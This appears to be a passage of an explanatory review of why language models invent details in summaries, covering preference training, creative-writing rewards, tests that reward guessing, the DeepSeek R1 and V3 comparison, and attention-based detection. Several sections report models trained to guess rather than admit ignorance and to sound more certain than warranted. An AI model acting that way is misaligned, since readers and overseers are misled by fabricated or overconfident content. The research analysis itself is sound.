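Suppose people compare two summaries of the library report that are identical except that A includes the invented sentence "Firefighters pumped out the basement overnight". Nine people in ten don't check the source, and 60% of those prefer A because it seems more informative. The other one in ten checks and always chooses B. Overall, A wins 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6). To match this, the reward model has to score A higher than B by ln(0.54/0.46), or about 0.16.

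The next stage trains the language model to get higher scores, but usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal solution, the odds of writing A instead of B become

new odds = old odds × exp((r(A) − r(B))/τ)

where τ is the strength of the penalty. If the model originally added the firefighters 5% of the time and τ is 0.05, it will now add them about 57% of the time. A narrow majority among the raters has become a strong habit in the model, although everyone who checked the source rejected the sentence.

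The result depends on how many people check. If a quarter of them did, A would win only 45% of comparisons and the model would add the firefighters about 0.1% of the time. In this example, A would win half of the comparisons if one person in six checked.

Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the larger Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 requests with answers written by people, then gave it preference training on a larger set of requests. For the preference training, the fine-tuned model scored its own answers on how well they followed the instructions. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, an automatic judge preferred the preference-trained model's answers to the fine-tuned model's 72.9% of the time. They were also 22% longer for biographies and more than 60% longer on two other sets of factual requests.

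| Requests | Correct facts, before and after | Wrong facts, before and after | Share correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 44.7% → 42.3% |
| Factual requests from AlpacaEval | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 38.6% → 41.6% |
| FAVA, a mixed set of knowledge questions | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 54.4% → 52.9% |

Preference training increased the number of wrong facts in all three sets, but by very different amounts. An average biography gained 3.5 correct facts and 8.2 wrong ones, while an average FAVA answer gained 6.9 correct facts and only one wrong one. The reward for detail seems to do the most harm when the model has few correct facts left to add. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the model gave a fairly short answer before preference training and a detailed biography with many errors afterward. Both versions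 were mostly right about Ji Sung, a much better-known actor.

When Lin and colleagues added a separate reward for accuracy, wrong facts per biography fell from 35.0 to 30.3, and the answers stayed about as helpful as before. This supports the idea that the errors depend on which behavior training rewards.

These results measure factuality, because the models wrote from memory. A request for a summary comes with a document, so the model has less need to guess. But a short document has few facts to use. The report on the Whitby library is only four sentences long, and a model that has learned to write full answers could run out of material well before its summary looked full. It will then make a benign addition if it knows something true about Whitby, but otherwise it may invent a detail such as the firefighters.

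### Do habits from open-ended requests spread to summaries?

In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on general requests makes a model less faithful to a document. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on tasks that come with a text, such as summarising news articles and answering questions from supplied passages. They then fine-tuned it on about 257,000 general requests and answers, after removing examples that came with a document.

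The second round raised the model's score for following general instructions, as judged by GPT-4, from 0.30 to 0.74. But its faithfulness score on summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55, even though the prompts for these tasks explicitly told the model not to include new information. The general examples had therefore made the model less faithful to the source.

Longer answers explain only part of the drop in faithfulness. The second round also taught the model to write more, so Wu and colleagues looked separately at outputs no longer than the reference answer and at outputs more than 100 tokens longer. Faithfulness fell substantially in both groups, though further in the long outputs.

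The size of the drop is less certain, because an automatic program did the scoring. It compared each output sentence with every source sentence and kept the highest support score. This can penalise a faithful sentence that combines two parts of the source. For example, "A burst pipe damaged 400 items" draws on two sentences of the library report, and neither supports the whole claim. If the second round taught the model to paraphrase and combine more freely, part of the drop could reflect a change of style.

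Another possibility is that the model may have forgotten some of what it learned in the first round. Wu and colleagues also ran the experiment in the opposite order, starting from Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B that already followed general instructions. Training it on tasks with documents cut its instruction-following score by 37.9%. Damage in both directions would fit the idea that each new round of fine-tuning partly overwrites the one before. In the original order, the model kept most of its skill at the tasks with documents, where the overlap between its outputs and the reference answers fell only from 0.34 to 0.32, but overlap is a poor measure of faithfulness. Repeating the second round with unrelated material, such as arithmetic, would show whether open-ended requests do more harm than other training.

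The experiment shows that training on tasks without a document can make a model less faithful when it has one, and the explanation depends on this kind of spread. It doesn't show that preference training has the same effect, because it used only imitation, with no reward model. It also doesn't isolate creative writing, which was only one of many kinds of request in the general examples. Wu and colleagues later reduced the conflict by training a model further on its own best-rated answers, so the two skills don't have to compete to this extent.

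### Rewards for good stories

If rewards for detail lead models to invent things, rewards for creative writing could be a cause. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) shows what such a reward can look like. It uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others write stories in response. Readers vote for the stories they like, so two stories written for the same idea can be compared by their votes.

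Votes also depend on things other than quality. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. They also required a clear difference in votes. The longer story won in 65.25% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until it won about half the time. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

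The best purpose-trained reward models, including one that used the Bradley–Terry formula, matched readers' choices on 78% of the test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general-purpose models tested as judges, matched them on 73%. A reward model trained without the step that balanced story lengths strongly favored the longer story in most cases. A developer who used it to train a writing model would have unintentionally rewarded length.

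Fein and colleagues also read 50 of the pairs to see what made stories win. The winners often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour. In one, a tyrannical queen wins over her opponents with absurd politeness. Losing stories tended to be dry or confusing, and one had so many characters that the readers could not follow it. So stories are rewarded for surprise, not simply for more detail, and a summary of a dull report can't be surprising without making something up.

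A reward model like this has no source document to check against, and doesn't need one for stories. But it could encourage invented details if it, or a model with similar preferences, were also used to score summaries. Fein and colleagues built models only to judge stories and did not use them to train a model to write. Their work therefore shows what a creative-writing reward model rewards, but not whether a model trained with it would also add details to summaries.

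Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used a creative-writing reward to train its chat model Kimi K2, as described in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). For tasks with no single right answer, such as stories and open-ended questions, K2 produced several responses and then acted as its own judge, comparing them in pairs using written criteria, some general and some specific to the task. Moonshot kept updating the judge on tasks whose answers a program could check, hoping this would also make its more subjective judgements reliable.

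Several parts of the method discourage needless detail. One of the general criteria favours concise answers. Moonshot also set a maximum length for each type of task and penalised responses that exceeded it. Most importantly, it trained a second judge to detect sentences that make factual claims without evidence in the context, and used its verdicts as a reward. This judge should penalise benign additions as well as false ones.

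But other criteria discouraged K2 from admitting doubt. They penalised phrases such as "this may not be accurate" and rewarded direct, decisive answers. Moonshot acknowledges that K2 may sometimes sound more certain than it should as a result. Under these criteria, a summariser that is unsure of a detail can score well by either dropping it or stating it as fact. The faithfulness judge rewards dropping it, but training without such a judge might reward stating it.

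K2 did well in tests of both creative writing and faithfulness, so a reward for good stories need not make a model less faithful to its sources if training also rewards faithfulness. Because Moonshot used both rewards, K2's results can't show what the story reward would have done alone. To find out, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model for the same length of time, one with a reward for stories and the other with a reward for something else, such as computer code, and have both summarise the same documents. If the copy trained on stories invented more details, the habit of adding detail would have spread from stories to summaries.

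### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also choose between versions of a model by their scores on standard tests. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most of these tests reward guessing. As an example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

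Their argument is a simple calculation. Suppose that a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's guess has a probability p of being right, then

expected score of guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Admitting ignorance scores 0, so guessing scores better on average if it has any chance of success. Even a randomly guessed birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine marked answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking scheme could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with some hallucination.

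They propose to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer and to tell the model the value of t. The expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so guessing pays only for a model that is more than 90% sure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, have since restated the argument in *Nature*.

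The calculation proves that guessing is the best strategy on such tests, but whether a particular model learned to guess from them depends on how far its developers trained and selected it for high scores.

This view also applies less well to summaries than to quizzes. A model that doesn't give the birthday in a quiz loses the point. But a model summarising the library report can leave out who pumped out the basement and lose nothing, because nobody asked for that detail. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Abstaining is especially easy in a summary, since the model can omit a detail without even saying "I don't know".

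Marking answers as right or wrong can even discourage additions. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating a long answer as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods. Suppose a summary has a 90% chance of being free of errors. Adding a detail with an independent 50% chance of being true would lower the summary's chance of passing to 45%. A test of faithfulness would be stricter, because even a true addition would fail.

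Guessing can raise a model's score if the test rewards completeness. One traditional measure, ROUGE, counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. If the reference is one of XSum's introductory sentences, a model that correctly guesses "2016" gets credit for a word that the article doesn't support, and a wrong guess lowers its score only slightly. Some requests also ask for specific facts. If a form has a box for the cost of the damage and the report doesn't mention it, a model that has learned never to leave a question blank may fill it in anyway.

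### Two DeepSeek models

The Chinese company DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same pretrained model, but trained R1 to write out its reasoning before answering. When R1 came out in January 2025, Vectara, a company that sells document-search software, had both models summarise the same set of articles. Vectara's hallucination detector flagged 14.3% of R1's summaries and 3.9% of V3's, as reported in its *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*.

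Reasoning seemed a likely cause, because a model that thinks at length about an article may stray from what it says. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* tested this by copying R1's reasoning about each article into V3's prompt and telling V3 to use it to write a concise summary. It also tried just asking V3 to think step by step.

| Model and prompt | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
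| R1 | 14.3% |
| V3 | 3.9% |
| V3 with R1's reasoning | 3.3% |
| V3 asked to think step by step | 1.5% |

V3's rate of invented details fell slightly. If R1's reasoning had contained many of them, V3 should have copied at least some into its summaries. R1 therefore probably added the extra details when it turned its reasoning into a summary, although the instruction to be concise may also have helped V3 leave things out.

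Vectara then had five people examine 50 articles for which the detector had flagged one model's summary but not the other's. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's, and sorted the hallucinations using the categories from *FaithBench*.

| Model | Benign | Other hallucinations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 33 | 13 | 46 |
| V3 | 7 | 12 | 19 |

Benign additions account for almost the whole difference between the models. For example, one source read, "Weekly Idol. The show is hosted by comedian Jeong Hyeong-don and rapper Defconn." R1's summary correctly called it a South Korean television show. In other summaries, R1 correctly described the film *Rio* as animated, identified the plants in a police raid on "an elaborate grow house" as cannabis, and identified an unnamed disease with over 150,000 cases by 14 March as COVID-19.

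Vectara calls this "overhelping", and the examples do look more like attempts to help than like fiction. The added details identify things the source leaves unexplained, and they come from the model's knowledge rather than invention. This supports the idea that training rewarded complete-looking answers more than it supports the idea that storytelling carried over into the summaries.

However, Vectara chose the 50 pairs because its detector disagreed about the two models, so they weren't a typical sample. The detector flagged R1 far more often, so most of the pairs were probably ones where it had flagged R1. Vectara warns that this selection may have inflated the benign share. The sample also can't show how many additions the detector missed in articles where it flagged neither summary.

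The size of the overall gap also depends on the judge. When Vectara used pairs of general-purpose language models as judges, R1's rate was between 3.09% and 4.37% and V3's between 1.99% and 2.99%. R1 was still worse, but by little more than one percentage point instead of ten. This may be partly because these judges overlook benign additions. In the 50 pairs, a language model using a similar prompt agreed with the human annotators on only 17% of R1's summaries, compared with 88% for Vectara's detector. Vectara sells the detector and presents these results as a reason to use it, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. But the disagreement also reflects whether benign additions count as errors, and a reader who welcomes them would see much less difference between R1 and V3.

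Vectara suggests that R1 might add these details because of how DeepSeek trained it, but writes, "We can only hypothesize". Later training is a plausible cause because R1 and V3 share a pretrained base. But the comparison doesn't show that R1 was rewarded for adding words like "South Korean", and its training differed from V3's in many ways at once. Training a model to reason also doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a slightly higher hallucination rate than GPT-4o according to Vectara's detector (2.4% and 1.5%), but a lower one according to all three pairs of language-model judges.

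Rewards for detail don't explain contradictions as well. If a source says a library will reopen in two weeks, "two months" is no more specific or vivid, so a reward for specific, vivid text wouldn't favor it. The BBC study also suggests that contradictions have another cause. The systems' rate of extrinsic additions was close to the journalists', but they made intrinsic errors in 16.9% to 19.9% of their summaries, more than twice the journalists' 7.4%, so they can't have learned all of those errors by imitation. Maynez and colleagues attributed the intrinsic errors to a poor grasp of the document as a whole.

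## The view that invented details come from reading and compressing, not from creativity

According to the third explanation, a model that couldn't write good fiction would still invent details in summaries, because summarising is hard. The model has to find the important facts in a document, keep them apart and fit them into fewer words, and it can go wrong at every step. If it loses track of how long the library in Whitby will stay closed, it can write "two months" even if storytelling and rewards for detail play no part. Contradictions like this one fit the third explanation best and the other two worst.

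If this view is right, errors should be more common when the source is longer or the summary rewords it more heavily, and they should depend on how well a model reads, regardless of how well it writes stories. Most of the evidence concerns four possible causes: knowledge from training that overrides the document, rewording, length, and the random choice of words.

### Stored knowledge against the source

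A model draws on both the source and its training when it chooses the next word of a summary. Each attention head weights every earlier word in the context, including the words of the source. Some heads, called copying heads, mainly make the heavily weighted words more probable. The MLP blocks (feed-forward networks) then add associations from training, such as the one between floods and firefighters.

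In the earlier example, "weeks", "months" and "days" had scores of 4, 2 and 1 after the words "expects the library to reopen in two". Suppose that copying from the source contributed 3 of the 4 points for "weeks", and that everything else came from stored knowledge, which favours "months" because flooded buildings often stay closed for long. If the copying heads contribute only half a point, the score for "weeks" drops to 1.5. Its probability falls from 84.4% to 30.7%, while that of "months" rises from 11.4% to 50.6%, so the summary will probably contradict the source. An invented detail can arise in the same way, except that the source has nothing on the subject to copy, so the scores come from stored knowledge alone.

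In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) looked for this imbalance inside Llama-2-7B, using answers, news summaries and other texts that the model had written from supplied documents. Human annotators had already marked the hallucinations, meaning statements that the documents contradicted or did not support. For each attention head, they calculated an external context score, which measures how similar the model's representation of the word it is writing is to its representation of the source words that the head weights most heavily. For each feed-forward block, they calculated a parametric knowledge score, which measures how much the block changes the probabilities of the next word.

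In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the external context score was higher on average for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. The parametric knowledge score was higher for hallucinated responses, especially in the later layers. The heads often attended to the right part of the document, but the information was lost before it reached the output.

To test for a causal link, Sun and colleagues disturbed the copying heads and amplified the later feed-forward blocks while the model processed truthful responses. Both changes made the truthful wording less probable, and had a larger effect than the same changes to other components. This shows that the components matter for faithful text, but not that the model would have replaced the truth with an invented detail. The scores also may not reflect how the model used the source, because a word that the source supports will usually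 resemble words in the source, however the model arrived at it. *LUMINA* (2025) makes the broader criticism that although such scores correlate with hallucination, nobody had checked that they measure the use of the document or of stored knowledge.

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, used a simpler measure, the share of attention that goes to the source instead of the model's own output. For one attention head, the lookback ratio is

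LR = A(source) / (A(source) + A(output))

where A(source) is the average weight on each word of the prompt and source, and A(output) is the average weight on each word the model has written so far. Suppose that there are 200 source words and 20 output words. A head that puts 90% of its weight on the source has averages of 0.0045 and 0.005, and a ratio of 0.47. If it puts only 60% there, the ratio falls to 0.13.

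Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B summarise 1,000 news articles. GPT-4o, which agreed with human judges 97% of the time in a small check, rated only 49.6% of the summaries correct. A simple classifier used the ratios from all the heads to tell supported passages from unsupported ones. When trained on answers to questions and tested on summaries, it ranked a supported passage above an unsupported one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With fixed stretches of eight tokens instead of marked passages, this fell to 66%.

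The classifier also improved summaries as the model wrote them. The model proposed eight continuations at a time, and the program kept the one the classifier rated best. Although most of the faulty summaries remained faulty, the number with errors fell from 510 to 414 on 1,000 XSum articles. Attention to the source therefore contains useful information about faithfulness, and *LEMON* (2026) still uses the lookback ratio to monitor newer models.

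Newer work suggests that stored knowledge can help a model stay faithful to its sources as well as lead it away from them. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) studied citations in reports that two Llama models wrote from up to 15 documents. Feed-forward blocks, which are associated with stored knowledge, were more active when the model cited the right document than when it cited the wrong one. The opposite would be expected if stored knowledge were simply harmful. The researchers suggest that stored knowledge can help to confirm what the document contains, and that errors arise when reading and recall are poorly coordinated. However, choosing a citation number is a narrow task, and the size of a block's contribution does not reveal its content.

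Attention heads also don't have fixed roles. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes experiments in which heads that favoured the context swapped roles with heads that favoured memory after the degree of conflict between context and memory changed slightly. A developer therefore can't count on making a model faithful by strengthening one head.

In tests, models usually follow a supplied document when it conflicts with what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a single supplied passage in about 94% to 100% of cases, whether or not they were confident of a different answer. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, even a passage on an unrelated subject led models to disregard a learned answer in more than 60% of cases.

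Models follow a passage less often when researchers simply swap the answer in it for another name, possibly because the new name often fits badly with the surrounding text and makes the passage less plausible. *CoRect* (2026) reports that, with ordinary decoding, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.5% on such a test and Llama-3-8B scored 60.7%. On a related test without swapped answers, Qwen scored about the same, 69.5%, but Llama scored higher, 68.7%. The two sets of questions aren't perfectly matched, but stored knowledge seems to account for some of Llama's errors and few of Qwen's.

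A model can also attend to the right part of the source and still misreport it. Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, tested whether the pattern of attention to a source could reveal errors. The best measure ranked translations that had lost all connection with the original as more suspect than correct ones about 96% of the time. For summaries, the method's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries, was about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. A checker trained to compare summaries with their sources reached 72%.

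Onyshchuk and colleagues conclude that unfaithful summaries often go wrong after the model has found the relevant words. Their test was crude for summaries because it averaged all the attention heads in a layer and used small models to process existing summaries. The attention it measured may therefore have differed from that of the systems that made the errors. Chuang and colleagues kept the heads separate, trained on marked examples and did much better. But the conclusion of Onyshchuk and colleagues agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that information gets lost after the heads retrieve it. It also fits the claim in *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) that errors in summaries tend to be subtle distortions of the source, whereas systems that answer questions from retrieved documents often ignore the documents.

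### Rewording

A program that copies whole sentences from a document can leave out context, but it can't easily change a fact. A program that writes an abstractive summary also has to choose new wording, which can change the meaning. Replacing "two weeks" with "a fortnight" is safe, but replacing "expects the library to reopen" with "the library will reopen" turns a forecast into a promise. *FEQA* (2020) described copying systems as largely faithful and noted that systems which reworded the source struggled to be faithful. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, attributes the greater risk in abstractive summaries to paraphrasing, which can produce false information.

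A system that copies more may also be better in other ways, so comparing different systems can't show that rewording itself causes invented details. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) therefore used the same pretrained model, BART, throughout. They sorted training examples into four equal groups by coverage, the percentage of words in the summary that also appear in the source, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group. Three people judged each copy's summaries of 200 texts. The faithfulness score is the percentage of judgements that were "faithful".

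| Training examples | Gigaword, coverage | Gigaword, faithfulness | WikiHow, coverage | WikiHow, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% | 81.3% | 67.8% |
| Second group | 60.6% | 79.5% | 85.3% | 76.2% |
| Third group | 73.6% | 86.7% | 87.6% | 80.4% |
| Most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% | 90.2% | 91.1% |

Gigaword pairs the first sentence of a news story with its headline, and WikiHow pairs a paragraph of instructions with a one-sentence summary. On both datasets, the copies of BART that reused more of the source's words were more faithful. The trade-off between rewording and faithfulness therefore holds even when the pretrained model is the same.

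The training examples were not the same, however, so the second explanation is still possible. A new word lowers coverage whether it paraphrases the source or adds a fact. For example, a headline writer who added "2016" would lower the headline's coverage if the story's first sentence didn't mention the year. The group with the least copying may therefore have contained more unsupported facts, and BART could have learned to add them too. Ladhak and colleagues avoided XSum because so many of its reference summaries contain unsupported facts. Gigaword has far fewer, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

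They also showed that rewording doesn't have to make a summary less faithful. For each text, they used the human judgements to pick, from the four summaries, the faithful one that copied least. On Gigaword, 98% of the chosen summaries were faithful, and their coverage was 63.6%. An ordinary copy of BART, fine-tuned on all the examples, copied more (76.1% coverage) and was less faithful (83.3%). So nearly every text had a faithful summary among the four, often one with plenty of new wording.

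People can't judge every summary in practice, so Ladhak and colleagues trained a program to make the selection. The summaries it selected had a faithfulness of 84.2% and a coverage, which measures copying, of 64.6%. At that level of copying, the trade-off between the four copies of BART would give a faithfulness of about 82%. The program's advantage over that trade-off was small, but its selections copied much less than ordinary BART's summaries and were slightly more faithful.

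The trade-off also seems to weaken in better models. For *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) had people check nine models' summaries of 225 texts. The texts ranged from news and medical papers to meetings and science fiction, and an automatic check had found an error in at least one model's summary of each. More rewording went with lower faithfulness in the older summarisers and the open models, such as Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, but not in the proprietary models, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. A capable model may be able to paraphrase without changing the meaning, as one would expect if the errors come from poor reading. But the proprietary models also differed from the others in their training, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

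Copying can also make answers less useful to readers. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) describes an audit of systems that answer questions with cited web pages. Their citations were more accurate when the answers stuck more closely to the pages' wording, but people found answers with more accurate citations less useful. Developers who train a model on people's preferences could therefore discourage copying without meaning to.

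A summary can use new wording and still be accurate. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, flagged 22 of 50 news summaries by one model as a high risk for hallucination because they had many more new phrases than the reference summaries. They did not check whether those summaries were faithful, so the figure measures only rewording.

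### Long sources and long summaries

The largest body of evidence on length comes from tests of question answering, not summarization. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 172 billion tokens of text. Roig used templates to turn a database of made-up facts into documents, so the correct answer to every question was known in advance and no person or model had to judge the responses.

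Some questions were traps that asked about things found nowhere in the documents, or about information that a particular document left out. The right response was to say that the documents didn't contain the answer. Roig calls the share of trap questions that a model got wrong its fabrication rate. The documents filled 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens, and Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures. Not every model could handle the longer contexts, so 26 took the test at 128,000 tokens and 11 at 200,000.

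The table gives the lowest fabrication rate that each model achieved at any temperature.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | not tested |

GLM 4.5's fabrication rate of 1.19% was the lowest in the study. The median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of the trap questions at 32,000 tokens, and no model stayed below 10% at 200,000. Most models fabricated more as length increased, but by very different amounts. Qwen3 Next and GLM 4.6 started at the same rate, but at 200,000 tokens GLM 4.6 fabricated almost seven times as often. A few weak models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, fabricated less as length increased, although their overall accuracy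 fell.

The results fit the view that reading errors lead to invention, since the trap questions were of the same kind at every length and only the amount of reading changed. But longer contexts also contained more documents, and so probably more facts that resembled the answer to a trap question. A model that gives one of those facts has confused two documents, which is a reading error but not quite an invented detail. Length also can't be the main cause of invention in general, because the models that Bao and colleagues tested added unsupported details even when they summarized the short passages in *FaithBench*.

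A fact's position in the source also matters. Roig cites research on the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models have more trouble using information from the middle of a long text. This effect predicts that summaries will often omit facts from the middle, but it doesn't directly predict that models will replace them with something else.

Errors might also become more common towards the end of a long summary. As the summary grows, more of the context consists of the model's own words, and later sentences can build on an early mistake. Once the summary has mentioned firefighters, a sentence about how long they stayed becomes more probable. Dassen and colleagues describe a similar danger in long reports, where the model gradually becomes worse at matching claims to their source documents. They call this attribution drift, but their figures don't show it. The larger of their two models wrote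 longer reports, averaging about 1,090 tokens against 780, and got a smaller share of its citations wrong (19% against 31%). The larger model was presumably better at the task, which could hide an effect of length.

Counting the summaries that contain invented details can also give a false impression of drift. Suppose that every sentence of a summary has an independent 2% chance of containing an invented detail. A five-sentence summary then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a twenty-sentence summary has about a 33% chance. Longer summaries are more likely to be unfaithful even if the model's error rate stays the same from beginning to end. To detect drift, researchers have to compare the error rates of earlier and later sentences. Wu and colleagues' experiment with LLaMA-7B suggests some effect of length beyond this, because their faithfulness score was averaged over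 sentences and still fell further in long outputs, but they did not report where in those outputs the errors occurred.

### Random choices

Some errors may come from the random sampling of words, such as "months" in the library summary, which had an 11.4% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1. If many invented details arise this way, a lower temperature should make them rarer.

Roig tested temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 on 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the lowest fabrication rate in 47% of them, and a higher temperature did in the rest. Roig takes this as evidence against always setting the temperature to 0, and writes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication in most models.

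But this comparison is between temperature 0 and three other temperatures, so 0 would come out best only about a quarter of the time if temperature made no difference. The 47% therefore suggests that 0 was the best single choice for avoiding fabrication. The differences were usually small. DeepSeek V3.1, for example, fabricated 7.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 9.8% at temperature 1 with 128,000 tokens of context. Roig also shows that models repeated themselves endlessly more often at temperature 0. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 did this in 2.59% of responses at temperature 0 and 0.05% at temperature 1.

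The choice of model affected fabrication rates far more than the choice of temperature. At 32,000 tokens, the lowest and highest rates in the study were 77 percentage points apart. Llama 3.1 70B fabricated answers to about half or more of the trap questions at every temperature, including 0, so random sampling can't be the reason.

Chance may have more influence on which detail a model invents than on whether it invents one. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) starts from the observation that when a model summarises the same document several times, supported facts tend to recur while unsupported ones vary between summaries. If so, a model with a stable tendency to add something might mention the firefighters in one summary of the library report and a fundraising appeal in the next.

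### Why a model fills the gap

Supporters of the other two explanations can accept all of this evidence and still argue that a reading error explains why the model lacks a fact, but not why it writes something else instead. A model that has lost track of the reopening date could leave it out. According to the first explanation, it invents a date because the mechanism for inventing plausible details is still active. According to the second, it does so because training rewarded answers that looked complete.

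*MaxIM* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the second reply. It considers a summariser whose only reward is for keeping information that helps to predict some target, such as the answer to a later question. The argument applies when

H(Y) ≪ K log|V|

where H(Y) is the amount of information in the target Y, K is the number of tokens allowed in the summary and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The right-hand side is the most information that K tokens could carry. A summary of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could carry up to about 1,560 bits, while a yes-or-no question needs only one.

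If the reward depends only on whether a summary contains a useful fact, many summaries that differ in everything else would get the same reward. Training also keeps the model close to its pretrained starting point, so it tends to fill the rest of the summary with text that was probable there. This text is fluent and suits the subject, but it may not come from the source. A reward for usefulness therefore permits invented details even when the model hasn't misread anything. A developer could prevent this by also rewarding faithfulness or by letting the summary end early.

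Supporters of the third explanation can explain some cases. A model writes from left to right and can't take back a word. Once it has written "Ruth Hale expects the library to reopen in", the sentence needs a length of time, and if the copying heads fail at that point, the model will fill one in from stored knowledge. A specific falsehood can therefore appear without any pressure to add detail. But nothing forced the model to begin a sentence about firefighters, or DeepSeek R1 to make the benign additions in its summaries, which read perfectly well without them.

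Roig's results are the clearest evidence that missing a fact and inventing one are different failures. Besides the trap questions, which had no answer in the documents, Roig asked about facts that a single document did contain, and called the share of correct answers the grounding score. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same grounding score, 91.5% and 90.2%, but their fabrication rates on the trap questions were 3.4% and 49.5%.

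Fabrication also varied more between model families than with model size, so Roig suggests that some developers had specifically trained their models to resist it. This supports at least the part of the second explanation that attributes invention to training. But Roig warns that the rates may differ for summaries, where a model can leave gaps unfilled.

*UniSumEval* offers some evidence from summaries that misreading is not the only cause of invented details. Some of its texts had personal details removed, as companies often do to protect privacy, and all nine models hallucinated more on those texts. If models only made mistakes about what a document contained, there would be little reason to expect more mistakes after names were removed, since that leaves less to read and a summary can easily do without names. The gaps may have made the texts harder to follow, though, so some of the extra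 errors could still be confusions between the people who remained.

More facts don't always help. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) reports a test of 160 questions, each requiring a chain of three facts. When the model had retrieved passages, giving it one correct fact from the chain raised a measure of confident fabrication from 0.613 to 0.656. Without the passages, the same hint lowered the measure from 0.594 to 0.534, although that change was not statistically significant. The proposed explanation is that the passages contain material that seems to fit the model's guesses about the other two facts. The increase is small, but it conflicts with the idea that a model invents details simply because it has too little correct information.

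Researchers could separate invention from omission in summaries by recording both the details a summary adds and those it leaves out. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) does this with items such as numbers and dates. It counts an item as hallucinated if it appears in the model's summary but in neither the source nor a reference summary, and as omitted if it appears in the reference but not in the model's summary.

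Suppose the reference summary of the library report includes "two weeks" and the model writes "two months". The method would count "two months" as hallucinated and "two weeks" as omitted, and this pair would suggest that the model misread or miscopied a fact. If the model's summary also gave a repair cost of £40,000, no omitted figure would match it, which would suggest that the model added it freely. But the method would also count "400 items" as hallucinated, although the source implies it, and would miss the firefighters because they are mentioned without a number or date.

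A more direct test would use three versions of the same report. The first would give the reopening date near the beginning, the second would put it in the middle of a hundred pages, and the third would leave it out. If reading errors are the main cause of invention, models should get the date wrong most often with the second version and give no date with the third. If a model supplied a date just as often with the third version, misreading the date could not be the cause, because the report would not contain it.

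## Do models that write better stories invent more when they summarise?

If storytelling and fabrication use the same machinery, the best storytellers might add the most to summaries, though perhaps only among models that are equally capable in other ways. If training rewards are the cause, the answer should depend on what each developer rewards. A company that rewards vivid stories but never checks other answers against their sources could get a model that writes good stories and inaccurate summaries. Rewarding accuracy as well could produce a model that does both well. If invented details come from poor reading, storytelling ability should make no difference in itself, but better storytellers should still tend to invent less, because more capable models usually both write and read better.

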